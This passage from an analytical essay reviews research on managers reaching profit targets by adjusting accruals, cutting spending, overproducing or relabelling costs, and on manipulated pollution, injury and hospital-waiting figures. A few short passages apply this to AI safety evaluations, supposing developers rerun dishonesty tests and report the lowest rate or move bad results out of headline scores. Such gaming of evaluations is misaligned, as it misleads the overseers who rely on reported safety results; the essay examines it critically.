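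Dechow and colleagues presented their findings as a joint test of two assumptions, that earnings management causes the gap and that the model can detect it. At least one appears to be wrong, but the results don't show which. They argued that low statistical power could not fully explain the results, because a difference between the groups of 0.7% of assets would have been statistically significant, and a difference of that size seemed feasible.

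By their own estimate, however, only 10% to 15% of the companies with small profits had moved there. For so few companies to raise the group's average by 0.7% of assets, each would have had to add about 5% to 7% of its assets to earnings. Most would have needed far less, since the earnings of the two groups differed on average by only 1% of market value. Smaller accrual adjustments could therefore have caused the whole gap without showing up in this test. The test that removed companies with positive discretionary accruals has a similar weakness. The model's estimates are so noisy that the test would have kept many companies that shaded their earnings and removed many that did not.

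This reply does not explain why discretionary accruals were also high among companies with small losses. In the simplest account, a manager who is going to report a loss anyway has no reason to make it slightly smaller. Perhaps some managers tried to reach zero but failed because their auditors refused the last adjustment, as Dechow and her co-authors suggest. Bonuses that rise with earnings could also encourage managers to inflate earnings whether they report a small profit or a small loss. Or the model used to estimate discretionary accruals may be biased for companies with earnings near zero.

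The evidence that earnings reverse in the following year is mixed too. Degeorge and colleagues looked at companies with a strong last quarter. Those that had missed the previous year's earnings by one to five cents a share improved by an average of 9.5 cents in the following year, while those that had matched them or beaten them by up to four cents improved by only 7.1 cents. Such a gap would appear if some companies in the second group had borrowed from the next year's profit. But companies that had beaten the previous year's earnings by five to nine cents, and so had less reason to borrow, improved by only 6.5 cents. For the target of zero earnings, Dechow and her co-authors found no reliable difference in later earnings between companies with small profits and companies with small losses.

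### Taxes and one-off charges

William Beaver, Maureen McNichols and Karen Nelson proposed in 2007 that taxes and special items (unusual gains and charges, such as the cost of closing a factory) could produce part of the gap even if companies weren't trying to reach a target. Profitable companies pay tax, which moves their earnings towards zero. Companies making losses often receive little or no tax back, so their earnings move less.

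Suppose 100 companies have pre-tax profits spread evenly between zero and 10 million dollars, and another 100 have losses spread evenly over the same range. A 35% tax on profits, with no refund for losses, leaves the profitable companies with between zero and 6.5 million dollars each. That range now has about 15 companies per million dollars, compared with 10 per million below zero, so there is a sharp break at zero even though every company reported honestly.

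Special items mainly affect losses. Large one-off charges are more common among companies making losses, and they turn small losses into big ones, which removes companies from the interval just below zero.

Taxes could account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A 35% tax rate with no refunds would produce about 1.5 companies just above zero for every company just below, but Dechow, Richardson and Tuna found 2.3. Special items could add to the effect. But neither explanation predicts a break at last year's earnings or at analysts' forecasts. The tax rate, for example, does not change at those points.

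### Scaling and sample selection

In papers published in 2005 and 2009, Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued that the gap was much more likely to result from how researchers prepare the data than from earnings management. Burgstahler and Dichev had divided earnings by market value. When Durtschi and Easton instead grouped earnings per share into one-cent intervals, or total earnings into $100,000 intervals, they found no gap at zero.

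They noticed that companies with small losses per share tend to have lower share prices than companies with small profits per share. For example, a company that earns one cent per share at a price of four dollars and a company that loses one cent per share at a price of one dollar are both one cent from zero. After division by price, the profit is 0.25% and the loss is 1%, so the loss is four times as far from zero. If this happened often enough, dividing by price would empty the interval just below zero.

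Researchers who divide earnings by market value have to leave out companies with no share price at the start of the year, and more of these companies report losses than profits. Durtschi and Easton object to this sample selection. When they put the companies back, the gap became smaller.

Burgstahler and Chuk replied that these designs hide the gap because they use the same interval for companies of very different sizes. They divided about 150,000 company-years from 1990 to 2009 into four equal groups by market value and looked for a gap in each, first with intervals of $100,000 and then with intervals adjusted for size.

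| Group | Median market value | $100,000 as a share of it | Gap with $100,000 intervals | Adjusted interval | Gap with adjusted intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | $7.5 million | 1.33% | Unclear | $20,000 | Unclear |
| Second | $50.1 million | 0.20% | Yes | $100,000 | Yes |
| Third | $235.2 million | 0.04% | No | $500,000 | Yes |
| Largest | $1,983.1 million | 0.005% | No | $2.5 million | Yes |

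The manager of a company worth two billion dollars can often make up a shortfall of much more than 100,000 dollars. The shortage of small losses among such companies therefore extends over many intervals, and no interval looks unusually empty next to its neighbours. 100,000 dollars is a large sum for a company worth 7.5 million dollars, so many companies of that size in the interval just below zero cannot make up the shortfall.

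Small companies also dominate the combined count near zero, because large companies rarely have earnings that close to zero in dollars. The distribution for the smallest companies happens to peak just above zero, where the test is unreliable. Durtschi and Easton combined the groups, which gave most of the weight to the companies for which the test is least informative.

Burgstahler and Chuk also checked the effect of dividing by price. They found the difference in share prices described by Durtschi and Easton only among companies with shares below one dollar. In the full sample, the interval just above zero had 762 more companies than the one just below it, and companies with shares below one dollar contributed 13 of these. To test the selection argument, they grouped companies by sales, so they could include companies with no share price. The gap remained in the three groups with larger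 sales.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that scaling and selection created the gap. It also shows how much the result depends on the researcher's choice of interval width. Burgstahler and Chuk reasonably based theirs on earlier studies and on the size of error that auditors usually tolerate. A researcher who tried many widths and published the one with the clearest gap would also be shading the results.

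Other researchers avoided most of this argument by comparing different measures of earnings for the same companies. John Jacob and Bjorn Jorgensen compared earnings for the official financial year with earnings for twelve-month periods ending in other quarters, which attract much less attention. Dain Donelson and his colleagues studied companies that had restated their earnings in connection with lawsuits, and compared the original figures with the corrected ones. Burgstahler and Chuk report that in both cases the gap appeared where managers had an incentive to reach the target, but not where they had little. Scaling and selection would have affected both measures in the same way.

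The comparison with restatements is especially useful because it shows the same companies' earnings before and after a correction. But companies that restate their accounts and face lawsuits are not typical, so the comparison is better evidence that earnings management can create gaps than of how often it does.

### After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts and required companies to assess their internal controls. Thomas Gilliam and his co-authors reported in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* that the gap at zero had disappeared after the act. They also found no change in the features of the data to which Durtschi and Easton had attributed the gap. Burgstahler and Chuk treat this as further evidence against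 the mechanical explanations, because if those features had caused the gap, it should have persisted.

The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the act closed the gap. In the figures from Dechow and colleagues, the ratio of companies with small profits to companies with small losses had already fallen from 4.26 in 1991 to 1.31 in 2000, two years before the act. New listing rules at the New York Stock Exchange may have contributed. Until 1995 the exchange strongly favoured profitable companies, which kept some companies with losses out of the data. It then began to admit them if they met other conditions. Among companies on that exchange, the ratio was 2.68 before the change and 1.76 afterwards.

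Managers may also have turned to meeting analysts' forecasts, where the bunching grew during the 1990s, or switched from adjusting accounting estimates to changing the business itself. The second shift would not by itself explain why the gap closed, because changes in the business would still move earnings across zero.

Burgstahler and Chuk cite a 2006 study in which Holger Daske, Günther Gebhardt and Stuart McLeay also found gaps at all three targets among companies in the European Union. These findings make it less likely that the gap was peculiar to American data or stock exchange rules, but they do not establish why the American gap closed.

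### Real effort and individual companies

Bunching can come from people doing their jobs better. Dechow and her co-authors point out that employees may work harder when they have a clear goal, such as making a profit. If a sales team wins two extra orders in December and turns a small loss into a small profit, the company's accounts are still accurate. In the study's sample, cash flow averaged 4.9% of assets among companies with small profits and 3.3% among companies with small losses. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence, because cash flow is part of earnings and companies with higher earnings usually have more of it. A manager who cuts useful research to save money would also increase cash flow.

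A researcher also cannot use the gap to tell which companies managed their earnings. If 10% to 15% of companies with small profits are surplus, the other 85% to 90% would have reported small profits anyway, so an investor who accused one at random would usually be wrong. Burgstahler and Chuk still defend using the gap to find groups of companies that are more likely than others to have managed their earnings. That can work in a large study, where the companies that didn't manage their earnings add noise, but it is a poor basis for judging any one company.

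The same would be true if the dishonesty rates of many AI models bunched just below a limit such as xAI's old figure of 1 in 2. Some developers might have run the test several times and reported the lowest rate. Others might have kept training their models until they were honest enough to release, which is the purpose of such a limit. An outsider could not tell which developers had done which from the published rates alone, and would need to know what each developer did between its first test and the one it reported.

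## From 2005: changing operations or relabelling items to reach a target

Companies with small profits and companies with small losses had similar discretionary accruals, so if managers caused the gap at zero, many may have done so without changing an accounting estimate. A manager can cut the advertising budget late in the year or persuade customers to buy early. A manager can also leave the business and its total profit unchanged and move an ordinary cost to a line of the accounts that readers tend to ignore.

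### What executives would do to reach a target

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 companies, mostly in November 2003, and separately interviewed 20. They asked the executives to imagine that a quarter was nearly over and that profit might fall short of the target. The executives then rated the steps their company might take within accounting rules. These are the shares who agreed or strongly agreed, among listed companies:

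| Step | Kind of step | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut research, advertising or maintenance | Operating | 80% |
| Delay a new project, at a small loss of value | Operating | 55% |
| Book revenue now, if either quarter is justifiable | Accounting | 40% |
| Give customers incentives to buy this quarter | Operating | 39% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | Accounting | 28% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | Accounting | 21% |
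| Sell investments or assets to book a gain | Operating | 20% |
| Buy back the company's own shares | Operating | 12% |
| Change accounting assumptions, such as allowances | Accounting | 8% |

The operating steps had a significantly higher average rating than the accounting steps. Most of the difference comes from the top two rows, so executives seem to favor spending less and starting projects later rather than operating changes in general. Only 8% would change an assumption such as the bad-debt estimate, the kind of discretion that the accrual models were meant to detect.

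The executives also considered a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose cost of capital is 12%. The project is worth doing, but it would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share, and analysts expect $1.90.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
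| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The probability falls by 21 points when the project would make the company miss the forecast, which is good evidence that the target itself matters. In the last row, the company will miss by 50 cents anyway, yet only 12% of the executives were more willing to start the project than in the row before. The theories of bonuses and thresholds described earlier predict that the manager would accept lower earnings now, because the company has little left to protect, and Graham and colleagues expected this too. Instead, executives seem to dislike reporting lower earnings even when no target is within reach.

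The survey's best-known figure is about smooth earnings rather than targets. It found that 78% of the executives said their company would give up some value to avoid an uneven path of earnings. Of all those surveyed, 52% said a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. One interviewee described a company that had made an unexpected gain of 400 million dollars from a sale. The company paid for financial contracts that spread the gain over ten quarters, at 40 million dollars a quarter, to make its profit look steadier.

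Executives gave several reasons for preferring operating changes. One finance chief said that auditors can second-guess an accounting policy but cannot easily challenge a business decision made in the ordinary course of operations. Another feared that a regulator might later treat even a proper accounting choice as manipulation. The executives answered about sixteen months after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when the frauds at Enron and WorldCom were still recent, and they may have found it easier to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting an estimate. But the preference predates those scandals, since William Bruns and Kenneth Merchant found in a 1990 survey that managers considered it more ethical to manage earnings through operating decisions than through accounting procedures.

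Only about a tenth of the executives who received the survey replied, and they described what their companies might do in a hypothetical case. Their answers therefore show that many executives consider these steps acceptable, but not how often companies take them.

### Discounts, overproduction and spending cuts

Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, looked for such steps in published accounts. He worked out how each of three methods would affect a company's cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending. He defined discretionary spending broadly, as research, advertising, and selling and administrative costs.

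A company can use discounts to move sales from next year into this one. Suppose a product costs 70 dollars to make and normally sells for 100. In December the company offers it for 90 dollars, and 1,000 customers who would have paid full price in January buy it early. This year's profit rises by 20,000 dollars and next year's falls by 30,000. The discounted goods cost 78% of their sale price to make, compared with the usual 70%, so production costs are unusually high and cash flow is unusually low for the level of sales. Generous credit terms have much the same effect.

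A company can also cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and staff training. Accountants usually count these as expenses in the year the company pays for them, so a cut of one million dollars in December adds one million to that year's profit before tax. The cut also raises cash flow, whereas a discount lowers cash flow relative to sales, so cash flow alone is an ambiguous sign of earnings management.

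Overproduction relies on how accountants treat fixed factory costs. They divide a factory's fixed costs, such as rent, among all the units it makes, and count each unit's share as an expense only when the company sells that unit. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $420,000 a year and spends another $60 on each unit. The company can sell 10,000 units at $100 each, and it pays and receives everything in cash.

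| | Makes 10,000 units | Makes 12,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per unit | $42 | $35 |
| Total cost per unit | $102 | $95 |
| Revenue from 10,000 units | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of the goods sold | $1,020,000 | $950,000 |
| **Profit** | **−$20,000** | **$50,000** |
| Unsold stock at year-end | $0 | $190,000 |
| **Cash flow** | **−$20,000** | **−$140,000** |

The company turns a loss of 20,000 dollars into a profit of 50,000 by making 2,000 units that nobody has ordered. The 70,000-dollar improvement is the fixed costs now included in the value of the unsold stock (2,000 units at 35 dollars each). The company has 120,000 dollars less cash, before paying for storage. If it sells 10,000 units again the next year and makes only 8,000, the fixed cost per unit rises to 52.50 dollars and the company reports a loss of 90,000. Without the overproduction, it would have lost 20,000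 in each year.

Roychowdhury measured production costs as the cost of goods sold plus the increase in stock. In the example, they rise from 102% to 114% of sales. This measure is better than the cost of goods sold alone, because overproduction lowers that cost relative to sales and discounting raises it, so the two effects could cancel out. The measure also doesn't change when a manager uses accounting discretion to delay writing off obsolete stock, because the delay lowers the cost of goods sold and raises the value of the stock by the same amount.

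Overproduction does affect accruals, however. The $190,000 of unsold stock is an accrual, and it turns a cash flow of −$140,000 into a profit of $50,000. A model such as Jones's would probably treat much of it as discretionary, because sales have not grown. Managing accruals and managing operations are therefore harder to tell apart in the data than in their definitions.

### Normal operations and companies just above zero

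To find abnormal operations, Roychowdhury needed an estimate of normal ones, much as Jones had needed normal accruals. He fitted separate regressions for each industry and year, with every amount divided by the company's assets at the start of the year. The average coefficients were:

normal cash flow = 0.031 + 0.052 × sales + 0.017 × change in sales

normal production costs = −0.172 + 0.787 × sales + 0.040 × change in sales − 0.015 × last year's change in sales

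normal discretionary spending = 0.152 + 0.160 × last year's sales

Each equation also has a term for company size, which matters little except for very small companies. The spending equation uses last year's sales because if a manager inflated this year's sales, ordinary spending would look too low by comparison.

Suppose a company starts the year with $100 million in assets and has sales of $130 million, up from $120 million the year before and $110 million the year before that. Its normal production costs would be about $85 million. If its actual production costs are $90 million, its abnormal production costs are about $5 million, or 5% of assets.

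The equations explained on average 89% of the variation in production costs, 45% in cash flow and 38% in discretionary spending. A Jones model fitted to the same data explained 28% of the variation in accruals. The figure for production costs is high partly because companies that sell more have to make or buy more.

The sample had 21,758 company-years from 1987 to 2001. In 503 of them the company reported a profit of less than 0.5% of its assets, and Roychowdhury treated these as the suspects. He compared them with all the other company-years, after adjusting for size, profit and the ratio of market value to book value. He then repeated the comparison using only company-years with earnings within 7.5% of assets on either side of zero. In another version, he matched companies by the previous year's profitability, using the method of Kothari and his co-authors. The differences, as percentages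 of assets, were:

| | All other company-years | Only those near zero | With matched companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Discretionary spending | −5.9 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| Production costs | +5.0 | +2.8 | +2.8 |

All nine differences are statistically significant and have the signs that the three methods together would produce. Inventory also grew unusually fast at the suspect companies, as overproduction would require. Unpaid customer bills did not, so there is little evidence that easier credit played a part.

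A company with a tiny profit may be a weak business that has to offer discounts and saves money where it can. Roychowdhury's best reply is that companies with losses are weaker still, yet their production costs were less abnormal. When he plotted the average for each narrow interval of earnings, abnormal production costs peaked sharply just above zero earnings. An innocent explanation would need some hardship that affects companies with tiny profits more than companies with losses.

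The differences between suspect companies also fit his account. Abnormal production costs were higher among manufacturers, the only companies that can overproduce. Companies with more of their shares owned by institutional investors, such as pension funds, had lower abnormal production costs and higher discretionary spending. These investors are more likely to notice when a manager sacrifices later profit, but they seem to have little reason to discourage a sensible response to bad trading conditions.

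The size of the differences is a problem, though. The gap at zero suggested that only 10% to 15% of companies with small profits had moved there from a loss. If 15% of the suspects accounted for the whole 1.8% difference in spending, each would have had to cut spending by 12% of its assets. The 5.9% difference would require cuts of 39% of assets, which is more than the typical company's entire discretionary spending. A manager who faces a loss of 1% of assets has no reason to cut that much.

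Part of the answer may be that managers must act before knowing the year's result, so more companies may have changed their operations than turned a loss into a profit by doing so. But some of the measured difference probably reflects other ways barely profitable companies are unusual. The direction of the results is good evidence for real-activities manipulation, but the percentages are a poor guide to its size.

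Roychowdhury found smaller differences at companies that beat analysts' final forecast by one cent a share. Their cash flow was 0.7% of assets lower than expected, their discretionary spending 1.7% lower and their production costs 0.8% higher. When he used the forecast at the end of the company's year instead, the evidence was barely significant. Analysts keep revising their forecasts until shortly before the results come out, so the target may still change after a manager sets production in October.

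### Accruals and operations after Sarbanes-Oxley

If executives prefer operating changes because auditors and regulators pay less attention to them, stricter accounting rules should make such changes more common. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) tested this prediction on 87,217 company-years from 1987 to 2005. The researchers measured accrual management by the absolute size of discretionary accruals from the modified Jones model, and operating changes by Roychowdhury's three measures.

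Accrual management rose until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, especially steeply in 2000 and 2001, and then fell. Real-activities manipulation had been declining before the act and rose after it. Companies that narrowly reached a target after the act used fewer profit-raising accruals and more operating changes than similar companies had before it.

The peak in 2000 and 2001 could partly reflect honest losses, because a large write-down increases the absolute size of accruals just as an inflated profit does. When Cohen and colleagues checked the accounts of 12 companies with extreme values, they found large write-downs or restructuring charges at more than half. However, accruals that raised profit contributed about twice as much to the increase as accruals that lowered it, a pattern that write-downs would not produce.

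The evidence on operations is less consistent. After the act, abnormal production costs rose and abnormal discretionary spending fell, as the theory predicts. Abnormal cash flow also rose, which fits spending cuts but not discounts or overproduction. The researchers also summed the three measures into an index. According to the 2007 version of the paper, they did not reverse any signs, even though manipulation should raise production costs and lower discretionary spending. A company that did both could therefore look normal on the index, so the separate measures are more informative.

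The timing also doesn't establish that the act caused the switch, as Cohen and his co-authors acknowledge, because the scandals brought bad publicity and highly visible prosecutions at the same time. And if the gap at zero disappeared after the act, a result just above zero was weaker evidence than before that a company had managed its earnings.

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis with different samples, models and definitions, and with data from after 2005. They replicated the study with mixed success, though they supported many of its conclusions. The decline in accrual earnings management and the rise in real earnings management depended on some research design choices, and companies' tendency to substitute one method for the other was weaker after the act. They warned against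 assuming that the two methods are substitutes. A shift towards operating changes after 2002 is plausible and has some support, but it is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

Executives' pay may have contributed to the earlier rise in accrual management. In the published version of their paper, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that profit-raising accruals were higher where executives held more unexercised share options and lower where they had just received new ones. One possible reason is that an option's exercise price is usually the share price on the day the company grants it, so an executive would want a low share price on that day and a high one later.

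### Choosing between the two by cost and timing

A trend across thousands of companies cannot show how one manager chooses between methods of managing earnings. In 2012 Amy Zang studied this choice at companies that had probably managed their earnings, since they had only narrowly reached a target. She reasoned that each method has its own drawbacks and that managers will use more of whichever has smaller drawbacks for them.

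Cutting research or discounting heavily is riskier for a company that is in financial trouble or behind its competitors, and harder when institutional investors are watching. Managing accruals is harder when the auditor is strict or when optimistic estimates from earlier years have left little room for more. Zang found that companies relied more on each method when the other was harder or riskier for them.

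Timing links the two decisions because a manager has to change operations during the year but can adjust many estimates after it ends. Suppose a manager expects in October to miss the target by 10 million dollars. He cuts spending by 6 million and plans to get the other 4 million by adjusting estimates. If December's sales then add an unexpected 3 million to profit, he needs only 1 million from the estimates. Zang found that companies made this kind of adjustment, using fewer discretionary accruals when operating changes had turned out unexpectedly large.

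Roychowdhury points out that managers take a risk if they rely on accruals alone. The shortfall at the end of the year may be larger than accountants can cover by changing their estimates, and by then it is too late to cut that year's spending.

Zang's analysis is better evidence of substitution than a simple correlation between the two methods, which is hard to interpret. For example, Roychowdhury found that abnormal accruals tend to be high when abnormal cash flow is low. He took this as a sign that managers use both methods at once, and he noted that overproduction by itself raises accruals and lowers cash flow. But Zang's conclusion also depends on models of normal accruals and normal operations, so errors in those models affect it.

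### Do operating changes harm the company?

In 2010, Katherine Gunny reported on companies that had narrowly reached zero or the previous year's earnings and showed signs of operating changes. In the following years, they performed better than companies that had narrowly reached or missed those targets without such signs. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if managers had damaged their companies to reach the targets.

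Gunny's result may indicate signalling. Borrowing profit from next year does less harm to a manager who expects a good year than to one who expects a bad year. If mostly confident managers do it, a company that reaches its target this way gives investors true information about its prospects. Reaching the target may also bring benefits that help the business.

The result is also consistent with the cuts doing real damage. Most of the finance chiefs Graham and colleagues interviewed hoped future growth would cover the later cost of managing earnings, so companies that expected to grow would have been more willing to make the cuts. Suppose a company's profit would have grown by $10 million next year, but a cut in research lowers it by $2 million. Its profit still grows by $8 million, more than that of a rival that cut nothing and gained $3 million. Gunny's comparison shows which companies did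 better, but not how the same companies would have done without the cuts.

Later evidence gives less support to the signalling explanation. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* found that abnormal operating decisions contained less information about future return on assets after Sarbanes-Oxley than before. The increase in operating changes also lowered the value of companies, and investors seemed slow to notice. Perhaps companies with poor prospects also turned to operating changes because adjusting the accounts had become riskier, which made operating changes a weaker signal.

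The executives' answers suggest that the damage is real but usually modest. Most of those who would give up value for smoother earnings would give up only a little, and many thought this better than the turmoil that follows a bad surprise. A loss that small would be hard to detect in later profits, even if every executive had described it accurately.

### Moving ordinary costs into special items

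Managers can also improve the figure that investors look at without changing either the business or the total profit. Analysts often ignore special items because they do not expect them to recur. They concentrate on core earnings, the profit from ordinary business. A manager can therefore raise core earnings by describing an ordinary cost as a special one. In this example, the manager moves 2 million dollars of ordinary wages and rent into a restructuring charge:

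| Millions of dollars | Correct labels | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary expenses | 92 | 90 |
| **Core earnings** | **8** | **10** |
| Special items | 5 | 7 |
| **Total earnings** | **3** | **3** |

If analysts had forecast core earnings of 9 million, the company now beats the forecast instead of missing it. Relabelling has almost no downside, since the company keeps its research programme and doesn't take profit from the following year. But the company needs a special charge large enough to hide the ordinary costs.

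In 2006, Sarah McVay tested whether managers were raising core earnings by labelling ordinary expenses as special items. She estimated what each company's core earnings should have been from its earlier core earnings, sales growth and accruals, among other things. Companies with larger special charges had higher core earnings than the model predicted, and the unexpected improvement tended to disappear the next year. Closing a loss-making factory can also raise core earnings, but that improvement should last. McVay concluded that managers had relabelled expenses, and she found evidence that they did so to meet analysts' forecasts.

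She recognised a weakness in her model. Many special charges are accruals, so a large write-down lowers the company's total accruals. The model then predicts lower core earnings, and the actual core earnings look surprisingly high even if the manager labelled every cost correctly. In 2010 Yun Fan and her co-authors used quarterly data and a model without current accruals. They still found signs of relabelling, mostly in the last quarter of the year, when companies have the most reason to care about the annual result.

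Relabelling leaves total earnings and cash flow unchanged, so researchers can't detect it by looking for bunching in total earnings or by modelling total accruals or normal spending. They could look for it only because companies publish the separate lines of their accounts. An outsider with only the headline figure couldn't check for relabelling, just as an outsider with only an AI developer's headline score couldn't check whether the developer had moved a bad test result out of it.

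## From 2014: the same tests on pollution, injuries and waiting times

Cities, factories and hospitals also report numbers about themselves, some of which measure harm. Economists have checked those numbers for misreporting with much the same tools that accounting researchers use on earnings. They have found that people respond strongly to limits on these numbers, but it is harder to tell whether people changed the record or the thing it measures. Under a four-hour limit, a hospital that hurries a patient out after 3 hours and 55 minutes has the same record as one that keeps the patient longer and writes down 3 hours and 55 minutes.

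### Chinese cities and blue-sky days

From 2000, China required 113 cities to report a daily air pollution index. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", whatever the colour of the sky. From 2006 to 2010, the central government's yearly environmental ranking gave a city 20 points for air quality if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those limits, the formula was:

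points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) / 55%

One more blue-sky day therefore added about a tenth of a point. The ranking could affect local officials' promotion, and their own cities supplied the pollution data.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, which a journal published the following year, obtained the confidential readings behind the index for 2001 to 2010. They looked for a break in the readings of PM10, the fine particles responsible for 74% of the days that missed the limit. An index of 100 corresponds to 150 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre of air. Their test estimates the height of the distribution separately on each side of the limit:

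θ = ln(height just above the limit) − ln(height just below it)

θ is close to zero if the distribution is smooth, and about −0.69 if readings just below the limit are twice as common as readings just above it.

The test found a significant break in 61 cities and none in 50. If no city had manipulated its readings, chance would produce five or six breaks among the 111. When the researchers repeated the test at 100 and 200 micrograms, where officials had nothing to gain, they found almost no breaks. Twenty-six cities had a break in their readings for sulphur dioxide, which caused only 9% of the bad days. An earlier study, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, found a break at the blue-sky limit in the published index of 37 large cities.

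Ghanem and Zhang tested the readings rather than the index because the index can create or hide a break in the distribution, as dividing earnings by share price might. For sulphur dioxide, each index point above 100 covers a range of readings about three times as wide as each point below 100. A city that reported honestly would therefore have more days just above 100 than just below, which could hide some manipulation.

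Officials sometimes close factories or require cleaner fuel to reach their targets, which does clean the air, but they can't control the weather. Suppose a city expects a reading of 160 and closes enough factories to lower that to 140. Wind and rain may still move the result by 20 either way, so the city will have days at 148 and days at 152, with no sharp break between them. A break at exactly 150 suggests that someone acted after seeing the reading.

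The rules made this possible because a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of valid data. A city could blame faulty equipment and discard some of the worst hours. On a day with 12 hours at 130 and 12 hours at 180, the true average is 155. If the city drops six of the hours at 180, the average falls to 147 and the day counts as a blue-sky day.

The test measures confidence that a break exists, not how many days a city misreported. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated that number in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*. For Beijing, their estimate was 4% to 16.8% of the blue-sky days reported each year.

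Ghanem and Zhang also checked the index against visibility, which weather stations record and local officials had no evident reason to influence. They formed 13 pairs of neighbouring cities and compared each pair's index on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rainfall. Nine pairs had differences that the weather did not explain, and these appeared mostly on clear days with little wind. The researchers suggest that residents are less likely to doubt a good report when visibility is high.

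This comparison assumes that pollution affects visibility in the same way in both cities, which may not be true if, for example, one is closer to the sea. Its results also didn't always match those of the break test. In three of the four pairs with no unexplained difference, one city had a break at the limit.

### Replacing the measurer

A city that subtracted 20 micrograms from every reading would pass the break test, because its whole distribution would move down without leaving a gap. Researchers could look for this kind of underreporting when China introduced automatic monitoring on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported PM10 at 654 monitoring stations just before and just after the change. Reported pollution rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

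A shift in reported pollution when the measurer changes is stronger evidence of manipulation than a gap in the reported values at a limit, because the researcher doesn't have to guess what an honest distribution would look like. That guess caused most of the disputes over earnings. With a change of measurer, the researcher only has to assume that the air itself did not change on the same day. Weather might change the air in one city that day, but it is unlikely to move readings in the same direction across many cities that switched on different dates.

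The comparison also measures the size of the bias. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the average increase was 28.2 micrograms, or about 30% of the average level after the change. Cities that lowered their readings only on days near the limit would have shown a much smaller increase. For example, taking 10 micrograms off one day in ten would lower a city's average by only 1 microgram. If false reporting caused the whole increase, cities were under-reporting on many ordinary days, or by very large amounts on a few. A break test could have identified many of those cities and still missed most of the under-reporting.

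New monitors might also read higher than old ones even when nobody manipulates the data, and that difference too would appear on the first day and persist. Researchers can check for it by running both kinds of monitor side by side, or by comparing the reports with satellite data. Readings rose in more than 70% of the 123 cities, but the increase was statistically significant in only 33 of them. The method is therefore much better at showing that under-reporting was widespread than at determining whether a particular city did it.

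Residents seem to have relied on the old figures. Greenstone and his co-authors found that online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automatic monitoring began, which suggests that people had been taking too few precautions.

The closest equivalent for an AI safety result would be an outside tester running the developer's own test on the same model, with the same prompts and tools. Epoch AI came fairly close to this when it compared reported GPQA scores with its own runs. If the outside tester also puts more effort into elicitation, a worse result could come from either the change of tester or the extra effort.

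### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

A threshold on one number can also change another number that has no threshold. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury and illness rates at American companies, using records for individual workplaces from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Rates were significantly higher at companies that had met or just beaten analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably.

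OHS Insider, a trade publication, reported that the records covered 2002 to 2011 and that about one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at the others. A company with 10,000 workers would have about 46 more injuries at the higher rate, an increase of roughly 12%.

The comparison groups on both sides of the forecast rule out some simple explanations. If weak companies were just less safe, those that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries. If a rush of orders raised both profits and accidents, the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most. As we would expect from real-activities manipulation, the higher injury rates also went together with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include safety training and supervision.

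The study still shows an association, and the difference is rather large to have come from only a few companies. If a quarter of the companies near the forecast had pushed their workers to reach it and the rest had not, injuries at that quarter would have to be almost 50% higher than usual. It seems more likely that many companies near their targets push for output and save money, including some that would have met the forecast anyway. Managers may not be knowingly trading injuries for profit. In a summary of the work, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers and workers may not realise how efforts to raise output can lead to injuries.

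Employers record these injuries themselves. A company that manages its earnings might also leave minor injuries out of its records, in which case the true difference is larger than 12%. The difference would be smaller if companies that just meet their forecasts keep more careful records, though there is no obvious reason they would.

### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target fell to 95% in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency visit. Managers who kept missing the target risked their jobs.

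Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving spiked sharply just before four hours. Data from a major American hospital had no such spike.

To estimate what would have happened without the target, they fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times outside the 180-to-400-minute range and extended it across the gap. They chose the upper end of the range so that the surplus of patients before four hours equalled the shortage after it. By this estimate, the target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in that range, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it cut from over four hours to under four.

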